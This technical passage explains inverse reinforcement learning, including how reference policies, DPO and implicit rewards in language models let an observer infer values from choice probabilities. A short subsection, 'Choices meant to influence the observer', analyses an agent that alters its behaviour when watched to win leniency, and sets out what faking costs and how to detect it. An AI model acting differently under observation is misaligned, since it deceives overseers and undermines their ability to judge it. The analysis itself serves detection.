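The same approach covers other quantities, such as how much more the agent values one policy than another. These also depend on the transitions, so they need a second correction. The observer can often calculate this correction from estimated value functions, without modelling the transition probabilities.

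The theory requires every choice probability to stay above some fixed positive number, because rare actions can make the corrected estimate unreliable. If the classifier gives an action a probability of 0.02, each appearance of that action in a sample of 100 observations moves the corrected estimate by 0.5. The problem is worse when the classifier has a large error. If the true probability is 0.01 and the classifier estimates 0.001, the logarithm alone puts the common action ahead by 6.91 instead of the correct 4.60. The correction then subtracts about 9 on average, so the corrected estimate ranks the rare action first.

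## Agents tied to a reference policy, including language models

Some agents incur a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy instead of receiving a bonus for randomising. Engineers have trained many chatbots this way, using an earlier version of the same model as the reference. Such an agent may give an action high probability only because the reference policy does, so an observer has to correct for the reference policy's probabilities before converting the agent's probabilities into value differences.

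### The inversion with a reference

The penalty is $\sigma$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy from the reference. This divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. In state $s$ the agent looks for probabilities $q(a)$ that solve

$$\max_q\;\sum_a q(a)\,Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a q(a)=1$$

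where $Q(s,a)$ already allows for penalties in later states. This is the entropy problem of an earlier section with $\sigma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ added to each action's value, so the same calculation gives

$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{b}\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)\exp\{Q(s,b)/\sigma\}}$$

Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ and taking logarithms gives the soft advantage:

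$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)\exp\{Q(s,b)/\sigma\}$$

The state value cancels between two actions, as before:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\sigma\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)}\right]$$

If the reference policy is uniform, the second logarithm is zero and the formula reduces to the original inversion. The KL penalty then equals the constant $\sigma\log|A|$ minus the entropy bonus, so the two agents have the same policy.

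The formulas also hold for sequential problems with discounting. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) uses this state value in the Bellman equation. The levels of $Q$ are still undetermined, as they were without a reference policy.

### When the reference reverses the ranking

Suppose the reference takes $a$ with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.1, the agent takes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and $\sigma=1$.

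| | $a$ | $b$ | Log odds of $a$ over $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.386 |
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.197 |
| Agent minus reference | | | −0.811 |

The agent takes $a$ four times as often as $b$, although it assigns $b$ an action value 0.811 higher. It doesn't always take $b$ because the penalty would be $\log 10=2.303$, which exceeds the gain of 0.811 over always taking $a$. Taking $b$ 20 per cent of the time gains 0.162 for a penalty of only 0.044.

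An observer who didn't know about the reference would conclude that $a$ is better by 1.386. The observer couldn't detect this mistake from the choices, because an agent with an entropy bonus that did value $a$ more by 1.386 would behave identically. The two agents would behave differently only if conditions changed. If $\sigma$ fell to 0.1 with the action values held fixed, the agent with the reference would take $b$ 99.7 per cent of the time, while the agent with the entropy bonus would almost always take $a$.

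### Tokens as actions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the chosen token is added to the end of the text, and researchers usually set the discount factor to 1. The network computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities that an engineer can read directly.

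In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a reward model to their judgments. They then train the language model to maximise this reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was after training on example responses. If training reaches the optimum, the log ratio of the trained model's probability for each token to the reference model's gives that token's soft advantage.

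The reference policy also corrects for some answers having more possible wordings than others. Suppose a model answers yes half the time, always in the same words, and no half the time, in ten equally likely wordings. The log probability of the yes response is then 2.303 higher than that of each no response. If the reference policy assigns the same probabilities, every log ratio is zero, which is correct because training changed nothing.

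### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used this inversion to train language models without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation. It treats the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action, so that

$$r(x,y)=\sigma\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}+V(x)$$

The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log odds of a person preferring one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels. The predicted preference then depends only on the log ratios, and training adjusts the language model until these predictions fit people's choices. Researchers call $\sigma$ times the log ratio the implicit reward.

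For example, suppose the two models assign these log probabilities to two responses:

| | Tuned model | Reference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | −50 | −52 | 2 |
| Response 2 | −45 | −44 | −1 |

The tuned model is more likely to write response 2, but response 1 has an implicit reward that is $3\sigma$ higher. At $\sigma=0.1$, the model predicts that people will prefer response 1 about 57 per cent of the time. Here $\sigma$ is known because the engineer chooses it.

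Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, extended the derivation to single tokens. If token $a$ turns text $s$ into text $s'$, then

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

When the log ratios are summed over a complete response, the intermediate state values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. A single token's log ratio is a soft advantage and can be far from its reward. If the reward arrives only at the end of a response, every earlier token has zero reward, but its log ratio is positive or negative depending on whether the token improves or worsens the prospects for the rest of the response.

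Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a summary of an online post about a job interview. They changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the tokens with the errors and stayed about the same for the others, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. This is one hand-picked example, and they call for larger studies.

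They also tested search, which should maximise the sum of rewards with the penalty included. This sum equals $\sigma$ times the tuned model's log probability, plus a constant. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. They interpret this as the search exploiting errors in the learned reward.

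Implicit rewards often fall during training, even for the responses people preferred. The average log ratio, weighted by the reference's probabilities, is the negative of a KL divergence, so it must be negative once the policies differ. In the example with $a$ and $b$, it is −0.037. Engineers often fit the reference to the preferred responses, so the average log ratio of those responses has to fall. So a negative implicit reward doesn't mean a response is bad.

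Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true, but van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward fits any policy with positive probabilities. The conclusion therefore holds even for a network with random weights, so we learn little about any particular model from it.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

People's comparisons may reflect advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes two paths in a task where every step has a reward of −1. Both take two steps, so their total rewards are equal. One follows the best route, and the other leaves the agent four points worse off than the best route would. Most people would presumably prefer the first path, but the usual model predicts indifference because it compares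 only the rewards collected along the way.

Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge by regret, the total loss from departing from the best decisions. An algorithm that fits a "reward" to such judgments learns the ordinary optimal advantage, which compares an action with the best one available and is therefore zero for the best action.

If the learned advantage is exact, treating it as a reward is a case of potential shaping, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. The agent can never get a reward above zero at any step, so it has no reason to look ahead and the discount factor no longer matters.

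A learned advantage is rarely exact, and comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step. If the constant makes the best actions worth 0.5 instead of zero, an agent that treats the learned advantages as rewards can gain by looping forever. If it makes them worth −0.5, the agent will try to finish as soon as possible, even when continuing is better.

To test this, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grids, comparing agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 trials, and the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task moved the best actions' values closer to zero but did not remove the bias.

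For chatbots, Knox and colleagues treat a whole reply as the action. Engineers have usually trained models to maximise the score of the current reply without counting later turns, which seems hard to justify in a conversation. But if the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns. For example, a clarifying question may help little at first but score well because it leads to a better answer. Adding such scores across a conversation as if they were rewards could give the model an incentive to prolong the conversation or cut it short.

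Regret and total reward give the same comparison between complete responses to the same prompt when no further turns follow. The distinction matters when an observer interprets each token's log ratio as the reward for that token.

### Rewards from the logits alone

More recent work looks for rewards in a language model without using preference data or a reference. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the $Q$ whose softmax makes the observed actions most likely. Ordinary language-model training maximises the same likelihood, so the trained logits are a solution. Subtracting the next state's log-sum value gives what they call the endogenous reward:

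$$\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sigma\log\sum_{a'}\exp\{\hat Q(s',a')/\sigma\}$$

Summing this over a response gives $\sigma$ times the response's log probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Endogenous reward therefore ranks responses to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them.

*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) contains a token-by-token proof of the connection between token probabilities and soft Q-values for models trained with an entropy bonus. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument for ordinary language models and concludes that pretraining builds a reward function that describes the logical consistency of the data. The proof does not support a conclusion this strong, because adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the token probabilities unchanged but changes the rewards of individual tokens.

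Li and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and claim accuracy only for comparisons between responses. They prove that the error in a predicted preference is at most $\sigma H\epsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any log probability. For a response of 1,000 tokens at $\sigma=1$, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.002, which is hard to meet because errors in log probabilities are largest for rare tokens.

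Their main test measures how often a method picks the better of two responses in the RM-Bench benchmark, where random guessing would score 50 per cent. The table compares the endogenous reward with two reward models trained on preference data and with asking the language model whether a response is correct.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
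| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking the model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The lead of 0.1 over the best trained model means little, because it comes entirely from chat and the four subject scores for the endogenous reward average 71.5, not the reported 70.2. Matching trained reward models without preference labels is still a notable result. But the test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so its logits reflect that training as well as the text it first learned from.

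Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Since the reward favours responses to which the original model already assigned high probability, some of the gain may come from reduced rambling. In their example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short solution. They show that a second round of training would add nothing, because the trained model is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

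The recovered reward depends on the instructions in the prompt. When told to judge as an academic, the model picked the right response in 77 per cent of academic cases, compared with 32 per cent when the instructions were about literature and art. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users can change the criterion without retraining. It also means that the recovered reward shows what a model favours only under the prompt tested.

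The theory assumes that the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for the true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the method's assumptions. But a common misconception may appear in more texts than its correction, and the endogenous reward would then favour the misconception. Li and colleagues accept that training on this reward could amplify such biases, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or fixed rules. The benchmark results suggest that likelihood often tracks quality, though much less in maths and code than in chat. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues warn that confidence scores based on token probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and they look for signs of correctness in the network's internal states instead.

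*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) converts probabilities to values in another way, by multiplying the probabilities by a tuned constant and then applying a log-softmax. The value difference between two tokens is then proportional to the difference in their probabilities, as for an agent with a quadratic bonus. Tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 get almost the same value, whereas the logarithmic inversion puts them $4.6\,\sigma$ apart.

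### Do implicit rewards generalise?

An implicit reward can fit every comparison in the training data and still be wrong about new text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the response. Both kinds were trained from the same language models on the same data. In one experiment, the preferred replies agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models were still right every time, but implicit rewards were right only 2 per cent of the time.

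Razin and colleagues trace this result, which is far worse than guessing, to how a training step changes token probabilities. Tokens that would fit in the same place compete for probability, so raising the probability of one way of saying yes can lower that of another. An observer should therefore be careful about treating a difference between two wordings as a difference between their meanings.

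Implicit rewards fared better when the subject changed, matching or beating explicit rewards when models trained on general chat were tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues also argue that an implicit reward can recognise good answers even if the model cannot write them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Implicit rewards were right in 99.3 per cent of new cases, against 98.0 per cent for explicit ones, although the models could not produce any correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the log ratio. Raising the probability of a correct route from 1 in a trillion to 20 in a trillion increases its implicit reward by about $3\sigma$, but the model will still almost never write it.

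Hejna and Sadigh's method learns $Q$ directly, and they found that fitting preferences alone gave poor results. Many erratic rewards fit the same comparisons, including some that jump from −100 to 100 after a tiny change in the state. They therefore added a penalty on large implicit rewards, and the method then performed about as well as more complex ones on simulated robot tasks.

### Unfinished training, sampling and missing references

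The inversion assumes that the tuned model is optimal for its reward and penalty, but training may stop early. Suppose it stops when the agent in the earlier example takes $b$ with probability 0.15 instead of 0.2. Then $b$ is ahead by only 0.462 in the log ratios, but by 0.811 in the reward used in training. The observer therefore recovers a reward that would make the unfinished policy optimal.

*IR$^3$* (2026) describes a method for detecting when models exploit flaws in their reward. The method searches for a reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. It does not need the exact training reward, and *IR$^3$* acknowledges that several rewards may explain the change. Finding one of them is a reasonable aim for someone auditing a model, though it doesn't show which reward the engineers used.

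Sampling can also distort the differences, because software often divides all the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which divides every log-odds by $T$. At $T=0.6$, the setting Li and colleagues used in their maths tests, the agent's odds of 4 to 1 for $a$ become about 10 to 1. An observer who compares these samples with the unadjusted reference finds $a$ ahead by 0.113, which reverses the correct ranking. If $T$ is known, the observer can correct this by multiplying the sampled log-odds by $T$ before subtracting those of the reference.

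A missing reference is harder to deal with, because companies may release a tuned model without the version it was tuned from. The tuned model's log odds still give differences in value, net of the penalty for departing from the reference. In the example, $a$ is better by 1.386 on this measure, which is how Rafailov and colleagues define their Q-function. These values are enough to predict the model's choices under current conditions, but they mix what the training rewarded with what the reference already tended to do.

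The method in *IR$^3$* still works if the observer can obtain responses from both models but not their probabilities. It trains a separate network to distinguish the tuned model's responses from the reference's, and the network's scores estimate the log ratio up to a constant for each prompt. An observer with access to human comparisons does not need the reference. The 2026 survey describes a method by Chen and colleagues that uses a separate model to learn token-level Q-values from preference data, so the values do not depend on how likely a language model is to write each token. Those values describe the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, which may differ from the tuned model's.

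## When the agent breaks the assumptions

When an agent breaks the assumptions behind the inversion, the observer still gets a plausible number, with no sign that the assumptions failed. Some violations distort the value differences, while others leave them correct but lead the observer to infer the wrong reward from them. Unless stated otherwise, $\sigma=1$ below.

### A temperature that varies

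If an agent takes one of two actions with probability 0.8, that action is better by 1.386 at a temperature of 1 and by 2.773 at a temperature of 2. An observer who assumes the same temperature in every state can therefore misjudge which choices matter most to the agent. Suppose the agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.8 in one state, when rested ($\sigma=1$), and with probability 0.7 in another, when tired ($\sigma=2$). The log odds are 1.386 and 0.847, so the observer concludes that the choice made when rested matters more. The true value differences are 1.386 and 1.695, so the choice made when tired actually matters more.

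The ranking of actions within each state is still correct, but reward errors spread to other states. In the earlier two-state example, the observer assumed $\sigma=1$ and used $a_0$ as the anchor, which gave $a_1$ a reward of 0.562 in state 1 and −0.825 in state 2. If the temperature in state 2 is really 2, the correct rewards are 1.185 and −0.201. The reward in state 1 changes because it depends on the value of state 2.

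### Several kinds of agent in one record

Suppose half of the agents in a record take action $a$ with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01. The pooled probability is 0.5, so the inversion returns a difference of zero, although the true differences are +4.595 and −4.595. Zero is also the average of the true differences here, but pooling does not generally give the average. If the second half took $a$ with probability 0.5 instead, the pooled probability would be 0.745 and the inversion would return 1.072, less than half the average difference of 2.298.

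In sequential problems, the mix of agents can also change from state to state. Suppose there are two kinds of bus manager, equally common, who replace an engine with probability 0.10 and 0.02 a month at any mileage. Among new engines, the pooled replacement rate is 6 per cent. After a year, most of the engines not yet replaced belong to the reluctant managers, and the rate is 4.1 per cent. The pooled log odds of keeping an engine rise from 2.75 to 3.15, so an observer would conclude that engines become more worth keeping as they age, even though neither kind of manager's log odds change with mileage.

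Repeated choices by the same agent reveal the mixture. In the first example, an agent that took $a$ once will take it again in the same state with probability 0.98, compared with 0.5 if every agent chose $a$ with probability 0.5. If there are two types and each agent's choices are independent given its type, three choices per agent are enough to recover both probabilities and the share of each type.

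Arcidiacono and Miller built this idea into Hotz and Miller's estimator in 2011. Their method starts with a guess about each type's choice probabilities and rewards, then alternates between two steps:

1. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each agent belongs to each type, given its recorded choices.
2. Re-estimate each type's choice probabilities and rewards from the whole record, weighting each agent by its probability of belonging to that type.

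For the mixture of 0.99 and 0.01, with three choices per agent, suppose the observer starts from guesses of 0.7 and 0.3 with equal shares. An agent that took $a$ all three times then belongs to the first type with probability 0.93. The estimate for the first type rises from 0.7 to 0.916 after one round and to 0.989 after two. The observer can then invert each type's probabilities separately. The method also allows an agent's type to change over time, so it can represent a hidden condition such as the state of an engine. The observer still has to choose the number of types.

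### Information that the observer lacks

Independent Gumbel shocks cannot represent private information that lasts from one period to the next. Suppose that, at a given mileage, half of Zurcher's engines are sound and half are worn, and he knows which are which. He keeps a sound engine with probability 0.95 and a worn one with probability 0.40, so the value of keeping minus the value of replacing is 2.944 for a sound engine and −0.405 for a worn one. An observer who sees only the mileage finds that he keeps engines with probability 0.675 and infers a difference of 0.731, which is wrong for both kinds of engine.

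The observer's transition probabilities will be wrong too. If sound engines break down in 2 per cent of months and worn ones in 20 per cent, the engines Zurcher keeps will break down in about 7 per cent of months, compared with 11 per cent if he kept them all. An observer who relies on the kept engines will therefore underestimate the risk of replacing fewer engines.

Some methods allow shocks to persist over time. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Reich (2018) that averages over the possible histories of the shocks step by step, and Bayesian methods by Imai and colleagues (2009) and Norets (2009). The Bayesian methods simulate the hidden variables along with the unknown rewards, and can drop the assumptions that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time. According to Rawat and Rust, allowing for persistent shocks is still computationally burdensome.

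The observer may also be wrong about which actions are available. If the petrol station is closed on half of all evenings and the commuter stops on 80 per cent of the others, the observer sees stops on only 40 per cent of evenings. The inversion then values driving on 0.405 above stopping, when stopping is really better by 1.386. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed such mistakes can be catastrophic in some cases.

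### False beliefs

If an agent has false beliefs, the inversion still gives the value differences as the agent sees them. The observer introduces the error by using the true transition probabilities to recover the reward from those differences.

Suppose the commuter believes that driving home on a quarter tank carries a 10 per cent risk of running dry, which would mean losing 130 minutes. If we ignore tomorrow's fuel, the commuter expects to lose 13 minutes by driving on and 10 by stopping. At a temperature of three minutes, the commuter stops on 73 evenings in 100. If the true risk is 2 per cent and the observer assumes that the commuter knows this, the observer will conclude that running dry means losing 650 minutes.

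The mistake matters if someone corrects the belief. With an accurate gauge, the commuter would expect to lose only 2.6 minutes by driving on and would stop on about 8 evenings in 100, but the observer would predict no change. Asking the commuter about the risk would help more than recording another thousand evenings.

### Inconsistent discounting and poor planning

The Bellman equation assumes a constant discount factor, but people often discount the near future more steeply. Suppose an agent divides a payoff that is $k$ days away by $1+k$. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, it compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10 with probability 0.92. If it chooses five days in advance, it compares 1.67 with 2.14 and takes the 10 with probability 0.38.

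The inversion returns the right difference for both choices, 2.5 in favour of the smaller payoff and 0.48 in favour of the larger one. No value of $\beta$ can explain both, because under a constant discount factor, adding the same delay to both payoffs never reverses their order. An observer who saw only the first choice could fit it exactly with $\beta=0.5$, and would then predict that the agent takes the smaller payoff 52 per cent of the time when choosing in advance.

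Short-sighted agents cause a similar problem. In the two-state example, suppose $a_0$ pays zero and the agent ignores the future. Its log odds of choosing $a_1$ equal its rewards for $a_1$, which are 1.386 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. An observer who assumes $\beta=0.9$ recovers rewards of 0.562 and −0.825, and so wrongly infers that the agent dislikes $a_1$ in state 2.

Planning errors can also affect the ranking of actions. A systematic mistake can be both serious and frequent, unlike the random mistakes that an entropy bonus can represent. If a chess beginner overlooks the same trap in 95 games out of 100, the inversion puts the losing move ahead by 2.944. This difference reflects how the beginner evaluates the position rather than how much the beginner wants to win.

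Researchers have tried to model such errors. Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting. Cundy and Filan (2018) added a bias that arises when people plan in stages. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Skalse credits Shah and colleagues (2019) with pioneering a different approach, learning the model of behaviour from data. He expects these improvements to reduce but not eliminate errors in the model, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

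### Choices meant to influence the observer

An agent that knows someone is watching may choose partly for the effect on the observer. Suppose that an unwatched agent takes $a$ over $b$ with probability 0.8. If being seen to take $b$ brings a benefit worth 2, such as a more lenient supervisor, $b$ becomes better than $a$ by 0.614 and the probability of taking $a$ falls to 0.35. The inversion recovers this new difference correctly, but the difference is not the agent's preference when nobody is watching.

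A soft-optimal agent can produce any record it likes, but if it switches from its best policy to another one in a single state, it loses $\sigma$ times the KL divergence of the new policy from the best one.

| Best probability of $a$ | Probability the agent displays | Difference the observer infers | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.386 | 0.832 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.614 |

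An agent gives up more value by hiding a strong preference than a weak one, so choices with high stakes are harder to fake. An observer can also compare watched choices with unwatched ones. In the example, the log odds differ by 2, which is the value of the influence. This comparison works only if the agent believes that nobody is watching when it makes the unwatched choices.

### Which errors the recovered reward can survive

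No model of behaviour is exactly right, so an observer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) identify such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for an observer with unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the recovered reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Their weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

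| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| Softmax of ordinary action values | A wrong temperature | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Soft-optimal agent | A wrong temperature | No simple rule |

The temperature here is a single number for all states. A wrong value rescales every reward equally, so it doesn't change rankings. The varying temperature described above is a different error, and neither softmax model tolerates it by the stricter standard.

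The weaker standard is much easier to meet when the model is a softmax of ordinary action values. For example, an ε-greedy agent whose favourite action is the best one meets the condition in the table. The inversion miscalculates that action's lead over the others, but the recovered reward still has the right optimal policy. The soft-optimal model has no such simple guarantee, because a soft-optimal agent may choose an inferior action most of the time if that action keeps more options open.

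By either standard, none of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in the trivial case where the agent's actions don't affect the next state and the discount factor is irrelevant. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that small errors in these values are not guaranteed to do little harm, contrary to what the two expected in 2022.

The later paper measures how wrong a reward is with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. An earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues (2022) used the ordinary distance between two tables of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that the ordinary distance can be very large for $r$ and $1000\,r$, which rank all policies identically, and very small for $0.001\,r$ and $-0.001\,r$, which rank them in opposite orders.

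Under the new distance, arbitrarily small errors in the policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities can provably make the recovered reward badly wrong. Errors in the policy can bring the distance as close to 1 as one likes. Errors in the discount factor or the transitions can bring it to at least 0.5, at which point the true and recovered rewards are nearly unrelated.

An agent whose policy takes $a$ with probability 0.501 prefers $a$ to $b$, but an error of 0.002 that lowers the probability to 0.499 reverses the ranking.

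**The discount factor.** An agent is indifferent between two actions. One costs 100 more today but leads to a state worth 111.1 more, which offsets the cost at $\beta=0.9$. An observer who knows the state values but assumes $\beta=0.89$ infers a cost of 98.9. Combining that inferred cost with the true discount factor and the same state values makes the costly action better by 1.1, so its predicted probability is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the cost and benefit were both ten times as large, the agent would still be indifferent, but the error would be 11.

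**The transition probabilities.** An action is assumed to lead to disaster with probability 0.001. A reward of −10,000 for disaster and 10.01 for safety then averages zero, so it predicts the same behaviour as a reward of zero for both outcomes. If the true probability is 0.002, the first reward averages −10.01 and the second still averages zero.

These are worst cases, and each requires near-indifference, large gains and losses that almost cancel, or extreme rewards on rare outcomes. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't establish how large the error will be in a typical application. An observer who can exclude such rewards in advance may do much better. Skalse and Abate accept this, but point out that the restriction must not exclude the true reward. They also suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data.

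### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

So far, the observer has assumed a model of how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly but has to infer both its reward and its planner, the procedure that turns the reward into the policy.

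Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any policy, because the planner could be one that produces that policy regardless of the reward. Watching the agent in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping but may not resolve this one. A machine that acts on the inferred reward could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the observed behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

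The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person's only reward is for following the policy, and the person maximises it at each step.
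- The person's only reward is for departing from the policy, and the person minimises it at each step.

Every explanation has to produce the policy, and each of these explanations needs only a few more lines of program once the policy is available. A reasonable explanation, they argue, is more complex because it also has to distinguish the person's biases from their preferences. Even if simplicity favoured the reasonable explanation over these, it would not rule out the opposite explanation, in which the person has the reward $-r$ and a planner that always pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. In that case, every value difference from the inversion would have the wrong sign.

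The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex. The absurd explanations are built from the policy, so they are slightly longer than the shortest program that produces it. If that program works by applying a person's actual way of thinking to their actual preferences, then the reasonable explanation is the simplest. It contains more information than the policy, but that doesn't make it longer, just as a short program that computes a long table contains more information than the table.

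A similar argument could be made against physics. "The laws of nature are a list of everything that happens" is an absurd explanation that fits every observation, yet few scientists conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws. But a physicist can test a proposed law by its predictions, whereas the absurd explanations of a person predict exactly the same behaviour as the reasonable one and differ only in what they imply about how to help. People may also have no single reward in their heads for the simplest program to contain.

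The opposite-reward explanation is harder to rule out, since reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. An observer can exclude it only by assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot justify them. The softmax rule includes the assumption that an agent is more likely to choose better actions.

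### Experiments on softmax choice

An experimenter who controls the payoffs can test whether choices follow the softmax pattern. The evidence from people is mixed. Skalse reports that Orsini and colleagues (2021) found observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models of inverse reinforcement learning.

Wilson and colleagues (2014) found that the temperature can depend on the situation. People played games with two slot machines. The experimenters dictated the first four choices, and players then had either one free choice or six. On the first free choice, players chose more randomly in the longer games, even when they had seen the same number of payouts from each machine. They also favoured the less familiar machine more in the longer games. This second effect is consistent with the theory, because information is worth more when players have more choices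 left to use it, and action values should include that benefit. The extra randomness is a problem for an observer who assumes the same temperature in both kinds of game.

Adding an option can change the odds between two others. Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008) describes a demonstration in which 100 students chose among a web subscription to a magazine for $59, a print subscription for $125, and a combined print and web subscription, also for $125. Another group chose without the print-only option.

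| | Web only | Print only | Print and web | Log ratio, both over web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 16 | 0 | 84 | 1.658 |
| Two options | 68 | Not offered | 32 | −0.754 |

Nobody chose the print-only subscription, so in any model that adds random shocks to fixed values, removing it should have changed nothing. Its presence seems to have made the combined offer look like a bargain. But this was an informal demonstration, and Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that such effects often disappear when people see or experience the options instead of reading numerical descriptions.

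Daw and colleagues (2006) found support for the softmax rule. Fourteen people each made 300 choices among four slot machines whose payoffs drifted over time. A softmax model predicted these choices better than an ε-greedy one, so the players' deviations from the best machine depended on how much worse the alternatives were. Adding a bonus for uncertain machines did not improve the fit, in contrast to the later result by Wilson and colleagues. The study supports graded choice, but ε-greedy is a weak alternative, and outperforming it does not establish the exact logarithmic relationship that the inversion uses.

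### Checks that an observer can run

The most direct check is to remove an option for a single decision and see whether the log ratio between the others changes. In the earlier nested logit example, it changes by 0.347. With 1,000 choices in each condition, the standard error of the change is about 0.10, so the observer would very probably detect it. Shared shocks, pooled agents and effects like the one in Ariely's demonstration can all change the ratio. Repeating the test on one agent at a time rules out pooling.

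An observer can also compare contexts that should not affect the agent's values, such as two wordings of the same question. With three or more actions, the observer can distinguish a change in temperature from a change in values. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one context, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 in another. The log ratios between successive actions are 0.693 and 1.099 in the first context and about half as large in the second. A doubled temperature explains this change because both ratios shrank by the same factor. A change in temperature could not explain a drop in only one of them.

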